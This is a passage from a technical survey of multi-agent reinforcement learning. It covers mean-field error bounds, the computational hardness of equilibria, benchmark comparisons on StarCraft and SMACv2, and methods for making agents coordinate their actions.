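N^(−log(1/γ) / (2 log S))

In the infection example with γ = 0.9, the bound shrinks roughly as N^(−0.29), so cutting it to a tenth would take about 2,900 times as many agents instead of 100 times as many.

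### Finite-horizon games between selfish agents

For selfish agents, the natural measure of error is the exploitability of the mean-field equilibrium policy when all N agents use it. Most earlier theorems for games with changing states showed only that this exploitability tends to zero as the population grows. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) derives an explicit bound on it for games with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

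Take two populations with slightly different distributions that follow the same policy, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can magnify the difference between them. The exploitability is then at most of order

H² × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) / √N

The proof follows the error through the game:

1. At the start, the real distribution differs from the predicted one by an amount of order 1/√N.
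2. Each step multiplies the existing difference by at most L and adds a new sampling error of order 1/√N.
3. Rewards change at most in proportion to the difference, so every agent's return stays close to its prediction. The same is true of an agent that deviates, because its own effect on the population is only of order 1/N.

The table gives the formula's values for a ten-step game, again without constants. An agent can earn at most 10 in such a game, so a bound above 10 is uninformative.

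| Magnification L | Bound on exploitability | Agents needed for a bound below 10 | Agents needed for a bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200/√N | 400 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 1,000/√N | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1.5 | 11,300/√N | 1.3 million | 130 million |
| 2 | 102,300/√N | 100 million | 10 billion |

With L = 2 and 20 steps instead of 10, the last figure rises to about 10¹⁷. When L is below 1, the sum in the formula is at most 1/(1 − L), and the bound grows only with the square of the horizon.

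A designer can roughly estimate L by starting a simulator from two slightly different populations and measuring how far apart they are after one step. This gives only a lower estimate, because L is the largest factor over all distributions and policies.

### A game in which a random imbalance takes over

Yardim and colleagues show that the exponential dependence on the horizon is sometimes real, and not just the result of a loose upper bound. Their example has six states and two actions, A and B. At even steps, each agent is in the left or right state and chooses A or B. At odd steps, it is in one of four intermediate states, which record its previous side and action. The agents then collect a reward and all move again.

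An agent's next side doesn't depend on its own side or action. If a fraction x of the population was on the left, each agent goes left with probability

½ + 8 × (x − ½)

and this probability is cut off at 0 and 1. In an infinite population that starts evenly split, x stays at ½ forever. In a finite one, random draws make the first split slightly uneven, and each round multiplies the imbalance by about eight. With a million agents, a typical first draw puts 500 more than half of them on one side. If that side is the left, and later draws add no noise, the split develops as follows:

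| Step | Share of agents on the left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.05% |
| 2 | 50.4% |
| 4 | 53.2% |
| 6 | 75.6% |
| 8 | 100% |

Once all the agents are on one side, they stay together. A billion agents would delay this by only one round, until step 10.

The mistake can roughly halve an agent's reward. Apart from some small terms, the reward for A is proportional to the share of agents on the agent's own side, and the reward for B is proportional to the share on the other side. Both are scaled so that the fuller side counts as 1. When the sides are equal, A and B give the same reward, and a small bonus for the less popular action makes choosing A and B with equal probability the unique mean-field equilibrium. When everyone is on one side, A gives almost 1 and B almost 0, so an agent that follows the mean-field policy receives about ½ per round, while one that always plays A receives about 1.

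By the resulting theorem, the exploitability of the mean-field policy grows in proportion to the horizon unless N is at least of order 2^H. This threshold is about a thousand agents for 10 steps, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. The constants in the proof are loose, so for a million agents it guarantees a positive gain only after about 115 steps, although the imbalance typically dominates by step 8.

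Always playing A is a simple and good policy for the finite game. If everyone follows it, no agent can gain much by deviating once the population is on one side, and each earns about twice as much as under the mean-field policy. The infinite model leads to the wrong policy because its population stays perfectly balanced, which no finite population can do.

### Structure that prevents the amplification

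The six-state game is a worst case, with a built-in amplification factor of eight per round. Amplification can't occur if an agent's transitions do not depend on the population. Two populations that follow the same policy then never move further apart, so L is at most 1 and the bound becomes H³/√N. Many congestion problems have this form. In the earlier example of drivers choosing when to leave home, the number of other drivers affects a driver's reward but not whether a driver who decides to leave does so.

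Dynamics that depend on the population are also safe if they reduce differences. If each agent has a fixed chance ρ of returning to a standard starting distribution at every step, as when new users replace old ones, L is multiplied by 1 − ρ. A game with L = 2 therefore stops magnifying differences when ρ reaches 1/2.

Agents can amplify an imbalance themselves if their policy responds to the population. In the grid example of Yang and colleagues, the policy multiplies a small imbalance by 2/T, where T is the temperature, so a small majority grows when T is below 2, even though the environment doesn't amplify it.

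### Stationary games

Many papers look for a stationary equilibrium instead, in which the population distribution stays the same over time and a single policy is a best response to it. Rewards continue forever with a discount factor γ. If the dynamics never magnify differences under any policy, Yardim and colleagues prove that the exploitability in the N-player game is at most of order

1 / ((1 − γ)³ × √N)

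With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent's discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ). Ignoring constants, the bound therefore becomes informative only at about 10,000 agents for γ = 0.9 and about 100 million for γ = 0.99, even when the dynamics are well behaved.

If the dynamics can magnify differences, the rate itself gets worse. For any γ above about 0.71, there is a game with six states and two actions in which the exploitability is at least of order

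N^(−log₂(1/γ))

The proof uses a version of the left-right game in which the imbalance at least doubles every two steps, while discounting multiplies rewards by γ² over the same period. When 2γ² exceeds 1, later errors contribute more to the total than earlier ones, and the total depends mainly on how long the imbalance takes to reach the whole population.

| Discount factor | Lower bound at a million agents | Increase in N that cuts it to a tenth |
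|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.001 | 100 times |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 3.8 million times |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | about 10⁶⁹ times |

These values omit constants and are small compared with the largest possible returns, which are 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. They also leave out whatever a deviating agent gains after the imbalance has taken over, so the true loss may be larger. The rate is more worrying, because adding agents barely improves the approximation for γ = 0.99.

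### Mean-field equilibria can be hard to compute

Even an accurate mean-field model may be too hard to solve to be useful. Yardim and colleagues prove that several versions of the problem are PPAD-complete, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game with a finite number of players. These versions have no polynomial-time algorithms unless all PPAD problems do.

In stationary games, finding a distribution that stays approximately unchanged is PPAD-complete even for a fixed policy. If the dynamics contract, meaning that they always shrink differences between distributions by some factor, one can find such a distribution by running them until it settles.

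For finite horizons, the problem is PPAD-complete even with two steps and transitions that do not depend on the population. One of the proofs builds a mean-field game from any two-player game:

1. Half of the population starts in a state that represents player 1 and half in a state that represents player 2.
2. In the first step, each agent chooses one of its player's strategies and moves to a state for that strategy.
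3. In the second step, each agent receives the average payoff of its strategy against the strategies that the other half chose.

Each half of the population acts like one player's mixed strategy, so an equilibrium of the mean-field game gives a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. The rewards in this construction are linear in the population distribution, and the problem is hard when the required accuracy is part of the input. With slightly more complicated rewards, it is hard even for an error of a fixed constant divided by the number of states. Neither result rules out fast algorithms for a fixed error such as 0.1 in games with many states.

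Population-independent transitions therefore make the approximation accurate, but they don't make the equilibrium easy to find. It is easier to find when the game also satisfies a monotonicity condition, which roughly means that agents prefer less crowded states. In these games, researchers have shown that fictitious play and mirror descent (which adjusts the policy gradually) converge to an equilibrium. Many algorithms for stationary games instead assume contraction and add a strong entropy bonus. Yardim and colleagues point out that this bonus biases the equilibrium the algorithms compute.

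### Agents that differ

Most of these results assume that all agents have the same rewards and dynamics. Real agents differ, and a designer can either treat them as identical or use a separate mean field for each group of similar agents. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study cooperative agents that fall into K known classes. With classes of equal size, the error bound is of order √(K/N), under the same condition on the discount factor as before, so splitting a population into four classes doubles the bound.

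This rate assumes that each class affects the others in proportion to its share of the population. If agents instead respond to each class's own distribution, however small the class is, the error becomes a sum of 1/√(class size) over the classes. For 10,000 agents split into classes of 9,975 and 25, the first formula gives an error of about 0.01 and the second about 0.21, nearly all of it from the small class. A small class with a large influence behaves much like the major player in the previous section, and its members may need individual treatment.

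Agents may also differ without falling into exact classes. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, start from any finite game and any way of dividing its players into groups. They replace the players in each group with identical ones, treat each group as infinite, and solve the resulting mean-field game. Every real player then uses its group's policy. The average exploitability in the real game is at most

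exploitability in the mean-field game + finite-population error + heterogeneity error

Treating each group as infinite introduces the finite-population error, which shrinks as the groups grow. The heterogeneity error comes from treating a group's members as identical, and it shrinks as they become more alike. It depends on the root mean square of the differences in rewards, so one player with unusual rewards among 10,000 contributes little. For transitions it depends on the largest difference, so a single player with very different dynamics raises the bound for everybody.

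The bound covers the average gain over all players, so a few players may still gain a lot by deviating. If one player in a thousand could gain 10 and the rest nothing, the average exploitability would be only 0.01.

### Choosing the groups

Larger groups reduce one error and raise the other. Cont and Hu illustrate this with firms that turn raw material into the same product and sell it at a price that falls as total production rises. A fraction α of the firms pays one price for raw material, and the others pay another. A model with one group uses the average price, which produces a heterogeneity error proportional to

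√(α(1 − α)) × (difference in price)

A two-group model has no heterogeneity error, but its finite-population error is larger than the single-group model's by a factor of √α + √(1 − α), where α is the share of firms of one type. This factor is 1.41 when the two types are equally common. With few firms, the single-group model can have the smaller total error bound. As the number of firms N grows, the finite-population errors of both models vanish but the single-group model's heterogeneity error stays the same, so the two-group model eventually has the smaller bound.

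Cont and Hu give a number of firms above which the bound for two groups is certain to be smaller than the bound for one. This threshold is proportional to 1/(α(1 − α) × difference²), where α is the share of one type and the difference is in price. Halving the price difference quadruples the threshold, and a 10–90 mix of types makes it 2.8 times as large as an equal mix does. The threshold is cautious, since for an equal mix the two-group bound is already smaller at about a sixth of that number of firms.

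When the players' characteristics vary continuously, the modeller must choose the number of groups, K. For a fixed K and a large population, the best grouping by this bound is the optimal K-means clustering, which keeps players as close as possible to their group's average. If one characteristic is spread evenly over an interval, the heterogeneity error falls as 1/K. With N players and finite sets of states and actions, the finite-population error grows as √(K/N). Balancing the two errors gives K of order N^(1/3), or about 10 groups of 100 for 1,000 players if the constants are similar.

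Continuous states and actions require many more agents. When they have d dimensions in total, with d at least 3, Cont and Hu suggest using on the order of N^(1/(d+1)) groups and estimate a total error of order N^(−1/(d+1)). With four dimensions, cutting the error to a tenth would take 100,000 times as many agents. These are scaling estimates, and the grouping minimises an upper bound, so another grouping may have lower exploitability in practice. The method also requires the designer to know or estimate each player's characteristics.

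Alternatively, the model can include each agent's type in its state, which keeps a single population. This enlarges the state space, and in continuous problems the extra dimensions slow the convergence further.

Graphon models handle a different kind of variety, in which agents are connected by a network. A graphon is a function that gives the strength of interaction between any two positions in a continuum of agents, and it describes the limit of a large, dense network. Dividing the continuum into blocks again produces a game with several populations. The blocks approximate a network structure the modeller has already assumed, whereas Cont and Hu choose groups without assuming one. Neither approach suits a network in which each agent has only two or three neighbours, because there is no large group to average over.

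### Sampling part of the population

Even when a mean-field model is accurate, the population distribution can be expensive to use as an input. With two states and two actions there are four combinations, and 999 other agents can divide themselves among these in about 167 million ways. With 99 others there are only 171,700 ways. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this difference to make learning cheaper. Their system has one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and n local agents, and it works in two phases:

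1. During training, the algorithm picks k local agents, ignores the rest and learns a policy for this smaller team.
2. During execution, the global agent samples k local agents at every step and acts as if they were the whole team. Each local agent samples k − 1 others and does the same.

The gap between this policy's return and the optimal return shrinks as 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on n. A sample of 100 therefore gives the same guarantee for a thousand agents as for a million. For the same reason, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country.

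The guarantee depends on a restrictive structure. A local agent's next state depends only on its own state, its own action and the global agent's state, so the population cannot amplify an imbalance as it does in the six-state game. The reward is a term for the global agent plus the average of a separate term for each local agent. Local agents therefore affect one another only through the global agent's choices, and they sample other local agents mainly to predict what the global agent will do. Anand and colleagues also list the Gaussian squeeze as an application, but its reward depends on the total of all actions and does not have this additive form.

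In their experiments, the learned policies improved steadily as k approached n. One sample size they suggest grows with the logarithm of n, which keeps the computation very small for huge populations, but the error then falls very slowly. With k equal to the natural logarithm of n, a million agents would use a sample of about 14, and 1/√k would still be about 0.27.

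## Testing a trained system for miscoordination

The guarantees and error bounds in the previous sections help a designer choose a method before training. After training, the designer can test the system directly. If the return is disappointing, the agents may lack information, follow one shared policy where they need different roles, choose independently where their choices need to match, or have settled on a poor equilibrium. Each cause needs a different fix. Three tests can tell most of these causes apart, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

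### Sampling joint actions in a frozen state

Independent choices are most likely to clash in states where several joint actions are equally good. The first test looks for clashes there:

1. Find such states. They often come from symmetry, as when two robots meet in a narrow passage. In a simulator, one can also estimate the return after each joint action and keep the states where the best ones tie.
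2. Restore one of these states exactly, including the agents' observations and the contents of any recurrent memory, and hold it fixed.
3. Draw the joint action many times, in the way the deployed system would.
4. Count the draws that combine parts of different solutions.

Vyaltsev and colleagues did this in their corridor experiment, where about half of the joint actions from separate draws were invalid. A thousand draws are usually enough. With that many, a clash rate near 50 per cent can be estimated to within about 3 percentage points. If none of the draws clash, the true rate is very probably below 0.3 per cent.

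For a product policy, one can calculate the clash rate from the action probabilities without sampling. Two agents in the XOR game that play 0 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 clash 9.5 per cent of the time. They have nearly committed to one solution, so a smaller entropy bonus or greedy action choice at deployment would probably remove the remaining clashes. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.6, the agents clash 51 per cent of the time and have not committed to either solution. With greedy choice they would always clash, because both would play 0. The test should therefore draw actions the same way the deployed system does.

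A clash rate of zero means that the agents have committed to one solution in that state, so they need no correlation there to earn the reward. If the agents communicate or choose in a fixed order, one can also measure how much that helps by pairing agent 1's action from one draw with agent 2's action from another and counting clashes again. The increase in the clash rate shows how often the dependence between the agents prevents a clash.

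Freezing the state matters because the actions of independent agents can still be correlated over a whole episode. Zhao and Li point out that agents with a factorised policy have correlated actions because they share observations. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, try to remove this effect statistically. They measure how well one agent's action predicts another's at the same step, beyond what the two agents' current observations explain, and found such coupling in 24 of 37 benchmark scenarios.

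This measure is useful for finding scenarios to examine, but it does not show that a task needs correlated actions. They trained the agents with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent learns its own value function, and with MAPPO, in which a central value function takes the whole state as input. Both draw the agents' actions separately, so for a policy without memory the true coupling is exactly zero. Memory can produce real coupling, because the agents remember related events, but an estimator that adjusts imperfectly for complicated observations can also report coupling that isn't there. Their baseline shuffles each agent's actions within an episode, which also cuts the link between actions and observations, so it does not reveal this error. They also count a scenario as coupled if the highest value for any agent, under any of up to four training set-ups, exceeds the average shuffled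 value, which would often happen by chance.

### Training four kinds of policy

If the agents clash or earn too little, the next test is to train the same algorithm with four kinds of policy and otherwise identical settings:

| Policy | What each agent's action depends on |
|---|---|
| Shared | Its own observation |
| Shared, with identity | Its own observation and its number |
| Separate networks | Its own observation, through its own parameters |
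| Autoregressive | Usually all observations, and the actions that earlier agents have chosen |

If performance improves when each agent's number is added to its input, symmetry was the obstacle, and the simplest fix is to keep that input. Separate networks can represent the same policies as a large enough shared network with agent numbers, so any difference between the two comes from how easily they train. If only the autoregressive policy does better, the task may need correlated actions, but the agents may also have benefited from the additional information. The top-K experiment by Gupta and colleagues left the same ambiguity.

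A fifth version resolves it, a product policy that receives the same observations as the autoregressive policy but not the other agents' actions. If this version closes the gap, the agents needed information and a communication channel would help. If it does not, correlated actions may be necessary at deployment, or they may only have helped the agents explore during training.

### The results of Fu and colleagues

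Fu and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2022. In the Bridge game, policies with agent numbers or separate networks reached the optimum of −0.48. QMIX scored −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48, well below even the shared policy's −0.64, and the results of these two value-decomposition methods varied widely across the three training runs. An autoregressive policy could not score higher than a factorised one that was already optimal, but it learned both solutions instead of one. The entropy of its choice at the bridge was 0.74, compared with 0.01 for separate networks, so it would suit a designer who wants varied behaviour.

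The StarCraft experiments used six training runs per map. The table gives median win rates on five of the ten maps.

| Map | Shared | Shared, with identity | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 35.3% | 89.1% | 44.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 42.3% | 84.4% | 37.8% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 79.9% | 88.3% | 11.4% |
| corridor | 92.6% | 100.0% | 82.2% |
| MMM2 | 92.3% | 90.6% | 13.0% |

Adding agent numbers to the shared policy helped on nine of the ten maps, while separate networks did worse than the plain shared policy on seven. On 6h_vs_8z, the version with agent numbers was the best of the three, but comparing only the plain shared and separate policies might have suggested that distinct roles are harmful there. Each separate network trains only on its own agent's experience, which is a sixth of the data when there are six agents. A poor result for separate networks is therefore weak evidence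 against giving agents different policies.

In scenarios from a football simulator, which involve few agents, separate networks did better:

| Football scenario | Shared, with identity | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Counter-attack, easy | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| Counter-attack, hard | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Corner | 27.3% | 21.6% |
| Pass and shoot | 43.4% | 53.3% |
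| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6% | 78.8% |

The pass and shoot result is odd because the task has only two agents, yet a value-decomposition method with an exploration bonus won 86.8 per cent of the time. Fu and colleagues suspect that rewards for moving the ball towards the goal led the policy-gradient agents into a poor local optimum. Changing the kind of policy would not necessarily fix this problem.

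Fu and colleagues also compared HAPPO with an autoregressive version of it on the same scenarios. In three scenarios, the two win rates were within two points. In the other three, the autoregressive version was 6.4 points better, 3.7 points better and 12.5 points worse, but the standard deviations were between 35 and 44 points, so these differences mean little. With three attackers, the autoregressive agents learned to pass the ball among all three, which independent policies never learned, but they did not win more often.

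### Deviations by one agent and by pairs

All four kinds of policy may earn the same low return because they have reached the same poor equilibrium. To check, a tester can hold the other agents' policies fixed and let one agent search for a better policy. If it finds one, training has not converged. If no agent can improve alone, the tester can let two agents search together and choose their actions jointly.

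Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, give a small game in which the second search matters. Both agents receive the same reward:

| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays A** | 1 | −100 |
| **Agent 2 plays B** | 0 | 100 |

If both agents play A, the reward is 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, because the reward would fall to −100 if only agent 1 switched and to 0 if only agent 2 did. The exploitability is therefore zero, even though switching together would raise the reward to 100.

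Zhao and colleagues use the game to show that autoregressive policies can also get stuck. Suppose agent 1 chooses first and tries B, and agent 2 replies with A. The reward of −100 lowers the probability of both choices, although only agent 2's reply was a mistake. Agent 1 may then stop trying B before agent 2 has learned the right reply. The theorems for this kind of training guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, so autoregressive systems need the pair test too.

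Joint policies that fail the pair test can differ in how hard the better solution is to reach. In this game, agent 2 would switch to B if agent 1 played B more than about 0.5 per cent of the time, and agent 1 would then switch too. Retraining with a little more exploration would probably be enough to leave the poor equilibrium. In the climbing game, two agents who play 1 and earn 7 also fail the pair test, since they could earn 11 by both switching to 0, but a little exploration would not get them to switch.

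In a task with many steps, each search for a better policy for one agent or a pair, with the other agents' policies fixed, requires a training run. Ten agents require 10 single-agent searches and 45 pair searches, though one can start with the pairs that affect each other most. A version that needs less compute changes the actions at one step only and then returns to the current policies. With five actions per agent, each state has 40 possible changes by single agents and 720 in which both members of a pair switch, compared with 9.8 million joint actions. If all agents see the state and none of these changes helps in any state, then no pair can gain by changing its policies while the other agents keep theirs. Checking a sample of states gives evidence of this but no guarantee.

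A system can pass the pair test even when a larger group could do better by switching together. Suppose three agents earn 1 if all play A, 10 if all play B, and 0 otherwise. When all play A, neither one agent nor two can gain by switching, but all three can gain by switching to B. If the agents have different rewards, a pair's deviation is worth pursuing only if both members gain from it. The two hunters who each receive 3 from hunting hare pass the single test but fail the pair test, since each would receive 4 if both hunted stag.

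### Independent PPO on StarCraft

Many people take StarCraft results as evidence that independent agents are good enough. The claim goes back to Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*. They ran IPPO on 16 maps with light tuning and compared it with published results for an early version of MAPPO. After 10 million steps, the median win rates were:

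| Map | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |
| 3m | 100% | 100% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100% | 100% |

IPPO also beat QMIX on the three hard maps in the table, which showed that agents could learn those maps without a central value function. PPO's clipping was important to this method. Without any clipping, IPPO did poorly on all six maps in the ablation, and a lower learning rate did not make up the difference.

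The experiment compared training methods. It did not test whether the joint policy should factorise, because agents trained with MAPPO and QMIX also choose their actions separately. The IPPO agents were also not fully independent, since they shared network parameters and so learned from one another's experience. The experiment did not show that central value functions are harmful either. Fu and colleagues built their policies on a later MAPPO code base, and when given agent numbers, these policies won 100 per cent of battles on corridor and 88.3 per cent on 6h_vs_8z.

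Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that some of these maps lack the obstacles found in small matrix games. They suggest that agents in a battle may be able to turn one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones, since a soldier can see whom its teammates are attacking and join in a moment later. They also show that IPPO can, in principle, suffer from relative overgeneralisation, so the good results reflect the maps as well as the method.

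### Open-loop policies and SMACv2

Two years later Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, questioned what the maps measure. They trained open-loop agents that saw only the time step and their own ID number, and so could only learn a script. These agents did as well as agents with normal observations on several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z. They failed completely on just four: 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

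Ellis and colleagues object that battles on these maps always start in the same way and contain little randomness, so agents can memorise their parts. The maps may still need close coordination, since a script can require it, for example if all the soldiers must fire at the same enemy in the same second. A fixed script is the easiest case for a product policy because it is deterministic. The maps also give agents such a wide view that they seldom depend on what only a teammate can see.

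The three hard maps on which IPPO beat QMIX are all among the four on which the open-loop agents failed, so the criticism undermines those three results much less than the perfect scores on easy maps.

Ellis and colleagues' replacement benchmark, SMACv2, draws the teams and starting positions at random. The open-loop agents learned no good policy on any of its maps. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically over three runs of 10 million steps each, which supports the earlier finding that a central value function adds little in these battles. The study did not include an autoregressive method, so it could not test whether the agents needed to correlate their actions.

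An extra challenge in SMACv2 tests for missing information. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is guaranteed to see it afterwards, and in the hardest setting the others never see it. Teams of six agents facing five enemies nearly solved several scenarios when every agent could see the enemies, but struggled to reach even modest win rates in the hardest setting. The policies were factorised in both cases, so the drop in win rate came from the missing information.

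### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies with more runs and tuning give mixed results on central value functions. Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO ten times on each scenario, without parameter sharing. They tuned the settings for each scenario over a grid of up to 24 combinations. The median difference favoured MAPPO in 29 of the 32 scenarios compared, often by a small amount. In the three particle environments, giving agents memory raised the return about three to nine times as much as the central value function did. Memory helped significantly in 16 of the 37 scenarios. *TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, reports that both methods do well in most of its scenarios and that IPPO is better in three.

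The evidence on autoregressive policies comes mainly from *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025), which compared methods on 43 tasks, with ten runs of 20 million steps per task and up to 40 tuning trials for each method and task. Several baselines reused existing tuned settings, so the paper's own method, MAGPO, was tuned more recently than they were. In the table below, MAPPO and MAGPO deploy factorised policies, while MAT and Sable choose actions autoregressively during both training and deployment. MAGPO collects data with an autoregressive guide that has access to all observations, and trains separate agents to imitate it. A penalty keeps the guide close to what those agents can reproduce.

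| Task | MAPPO | MAGPO | MAT | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m, win rate | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 10m_vs_11m, win rate | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SMACv2 with 10 units, win rate | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 26.3 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| Spread, 5 agents | −22.8 | −18.7 | −25.3 | −12.8 |
| CoordSum, 5 agents | 142.5 | 157.6 | 86.9 | 48.4 |

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022), which introduced MAT, reported that MAT beat MAPPO and HAPPO on StarCraft and football. In the newer comparison, MAT's average score was higher than MAPPO's on 19 tasks, lower on 21 and equal on 3. Sable, a later design, beat MAPPO on 28 tasks (including all 15 warehouse tasks), lost on 7 and tied on 8.

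MAGPO is the more informative comparison for choosing a policy class, because its agents act separately on their own observations. It scored higher than Sable on 17 tasks, lower on 18 and the same on 8. So on most of these tasks, agents do not need to choose actions in order at deployment to get the advantage that autoregressive methods have over MAPPO. Much of that advantage comes from better exploration or guidance during training, and a factorised policy can keep it. On 10m_vs_11m, for example, MAGPO won far more often than MAPPO and slightly more often than either autoregressive method.

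This works only if the agents stay close to the guide. When Li and colleagues had separate agents simply imitate an autoregressive teacher, the score on the five-agent CoordSum task fell to 19.6. In CoordSum, the agents must pick numbers that add up to a target, and they earn twice as much if an opponent fails to guess the first agent's number. A teacher can earn more by varying its choices, but separate agents that copy this variation miss the target. MAPPO beat both MAT and Sable on all four versions of the task, although CoordSum might be expected to favour correlated policies. The agents see the step count, so factorised policies could use it as a common signal to vary their numbers together, but the results do not show whether they did.

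Sable's clearest leads over MAGPO were on the three Spread tasks, where agents must cover different landmarks, and on the tiny warehouse with four robots. On 5m_vs_6m, the two autoregressive methods, MAT and Sable, were ahead on average, but the standard deviations of about 0.4 suggest that some runs learned the map and others failed. A designer might suspect that these tasks need correlated actions. However, MAT and Sable see every agent's observations, while the factorised agents see only their own. The study did not test a product policy with all the observations as input, so the extra information alone could explain the leads.

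## Adding only the dependence the task needs

If a trained team's actions clash or its reward is too low, the designer can choose among remedies that range from one extra input to a central controller that picks the actions in order. The more complex remedies can represent more joint policies, but they need more communication when the agents act and often train more slowly. It makes sense to start with the simplest remedy and move to a more complex one only if the problem persists.

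### Agent numbers and fixed conventions

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own number as an input. Fu and colleagues recommend always including agent-specific information, and their StarCraft results support this. A designer can also build in a convention, such as "the lower-numbered robot goes first". With a large enough network, numbered agents can represent any product policy without exchanging messages.

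Conventions fail when the team changes. If drones 1 and 2 always climb to relay a signal, the relay stops working when drone 1 breaks down. Sending up the two lowest-numbered working drones would fix this, but every drone would then need to know which others still work.

Partners from different training runs may also follow different conventions. If each run on the XOR game settles on either of its two solutions with equal probability, agent 1 from one run and agent 2 from another will succeed only half the time.

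A convention can also burden the same agent every time. If one of n agents must volunteer at each step, they can share the work by taking turns by step number, but an opponent can then predict who will volunteer.

### A shared random seed or public signal

A common random signal adds variety without messages. Let ω be a coin that shows 0 or 1, and let agent i in the XOR game play

aᵢ = (ω + i) mod 2

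The agents play (1, 0) when ω is 0 and (0, 1) when ω is 1, so they always succeed and use both solutions equally often. Both run the same program, which needs the agent's number as well as the coin as input. Without the number, the two agents would have identical inputs and could earn at most ½.

Harder games need more random bits. In the permutation game, where all agents must choose different actions, the signal must determine the whole permutation, so covering all solutions evenly takes at least 4.6 bits for four agents and 21.8 bits for ten.

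If every agent sees the full state, a shared seed can reproduce any joint policy:

1. Each agent stores a copy of the central joint policy and the same random number generator.
2. At each step, each agent feeds the state and the next random number into its copy, so all the copies draw the same joint action.
3. Each agent plays its own part of that action.

The seed can be drawn once per episode, as in Yorulmaz and Basar's definition of a correlated policy. Each agent then does the computation for the whole team, and no agent has to send a message.

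With private observations, a shared seed gives only mixtures of product policies. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these as the broadest class that agents can carry out without communication or quantum effects. The seed cannot carry what one agent alone has seen. For two agents, the probability of agent 2's action is

P(a₂ | o₁, o₂) = sum over ω of P(ω) × π₂(a₂ | o₂, ω)

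Agent 1's observation o₁ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so agent 2's behaviour can't depend on it. A shared seed therefore doesn't help in the variant of the XOR game where only agent 1 sees the coin, but a one-bit message would solve that game.

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* gives a way to train such agents. A central teacher turns random noise into joint actions, and the algorithm splits the noise into one public part shared by all agents and a private part for each agent. Each agent learns to reproduce its share of the teacher's action from its own observation, the public part and its own private noise. When they act, the agents rebuild the public part at each step from a common generator. An agent cannot reproduce coordination that the teacher achieves through another agent's private noise.

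The agents must also stay synchronised. If one of them skips a random number, the two coins in the XOR game become independent and the reward falls to ½, which is worse than a fixed convention. Reward alone also gives the agents no reason to use the signal when always playing one solution earns as much as mixing two. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, SIC, that addresses this by maximising the mutual information between the signal and the joint policy.

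### Correlated training with independent execution

Agents can also correlate their actions during training and then act separately. This helps when they struggle to find a good solution but don't need to vary it afterwards. One such method is MACPF, from Wang and colleagues, who proved that any correlated policy has a product policy with the same value. In MACPF, each agent scores its actions as

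score of aᵢ = own score(s, aᵢ) + correction(s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agents choose in order, using the corrected scores, and store the experience.
2. From the same batches, the algorithm learns one set of values for the corrected policies and another for the uncorrected ones.
3. It improves each kind of policy with its own values and an entropy bonus.
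4. After training, the agents drop the corrections and choose separately.

Suppose that in the XOR game the uncorrected policies play (0, 1), but each agent errs 10 per cent of the time. Without correction, they succeed 82 per cent of the time. If a correction makes agent 2 favour 0 after agent 1 plays 1, they succeed 90 per cent of the time. The corrected agents therefore fail less often, and the uncorrected policies learn from better data.

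The method does not force the uncorrected policies to match the corrected ones. If the data contained only (0, 1) and (1, 0), equally often and always with reward 1, neither agent would have a reason to prefer either action. The entropy bonus would then push both agents towards choosing each action with equal probability. Data from early failures can prevent this.

Wang and colleagues tested MACPF on a game with two agents, four actions each and two optimal joint actions. Its uncorrected policies reached an optimum in all five runs. QPLEX did so in 60 per cent of runs, FOP in 40 per cent, QTRAN in 20 per cent, and QMIX and MAPPO in none. On StarCraft, MACPF matched or beat the best baseline on 16 of 18 maps, and the uncorrected policies performed about as well as the corrected ones throughout training. Removing the correlated policies from training lowered performance on all four maps in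 the ablation, which is good evidence that the correlation helped. But on the corridor map MACPF won almost 70 per cent of battles, while Fu and colleagues' factorised policies with agent numbers won 100 per cent in a different training set-up.

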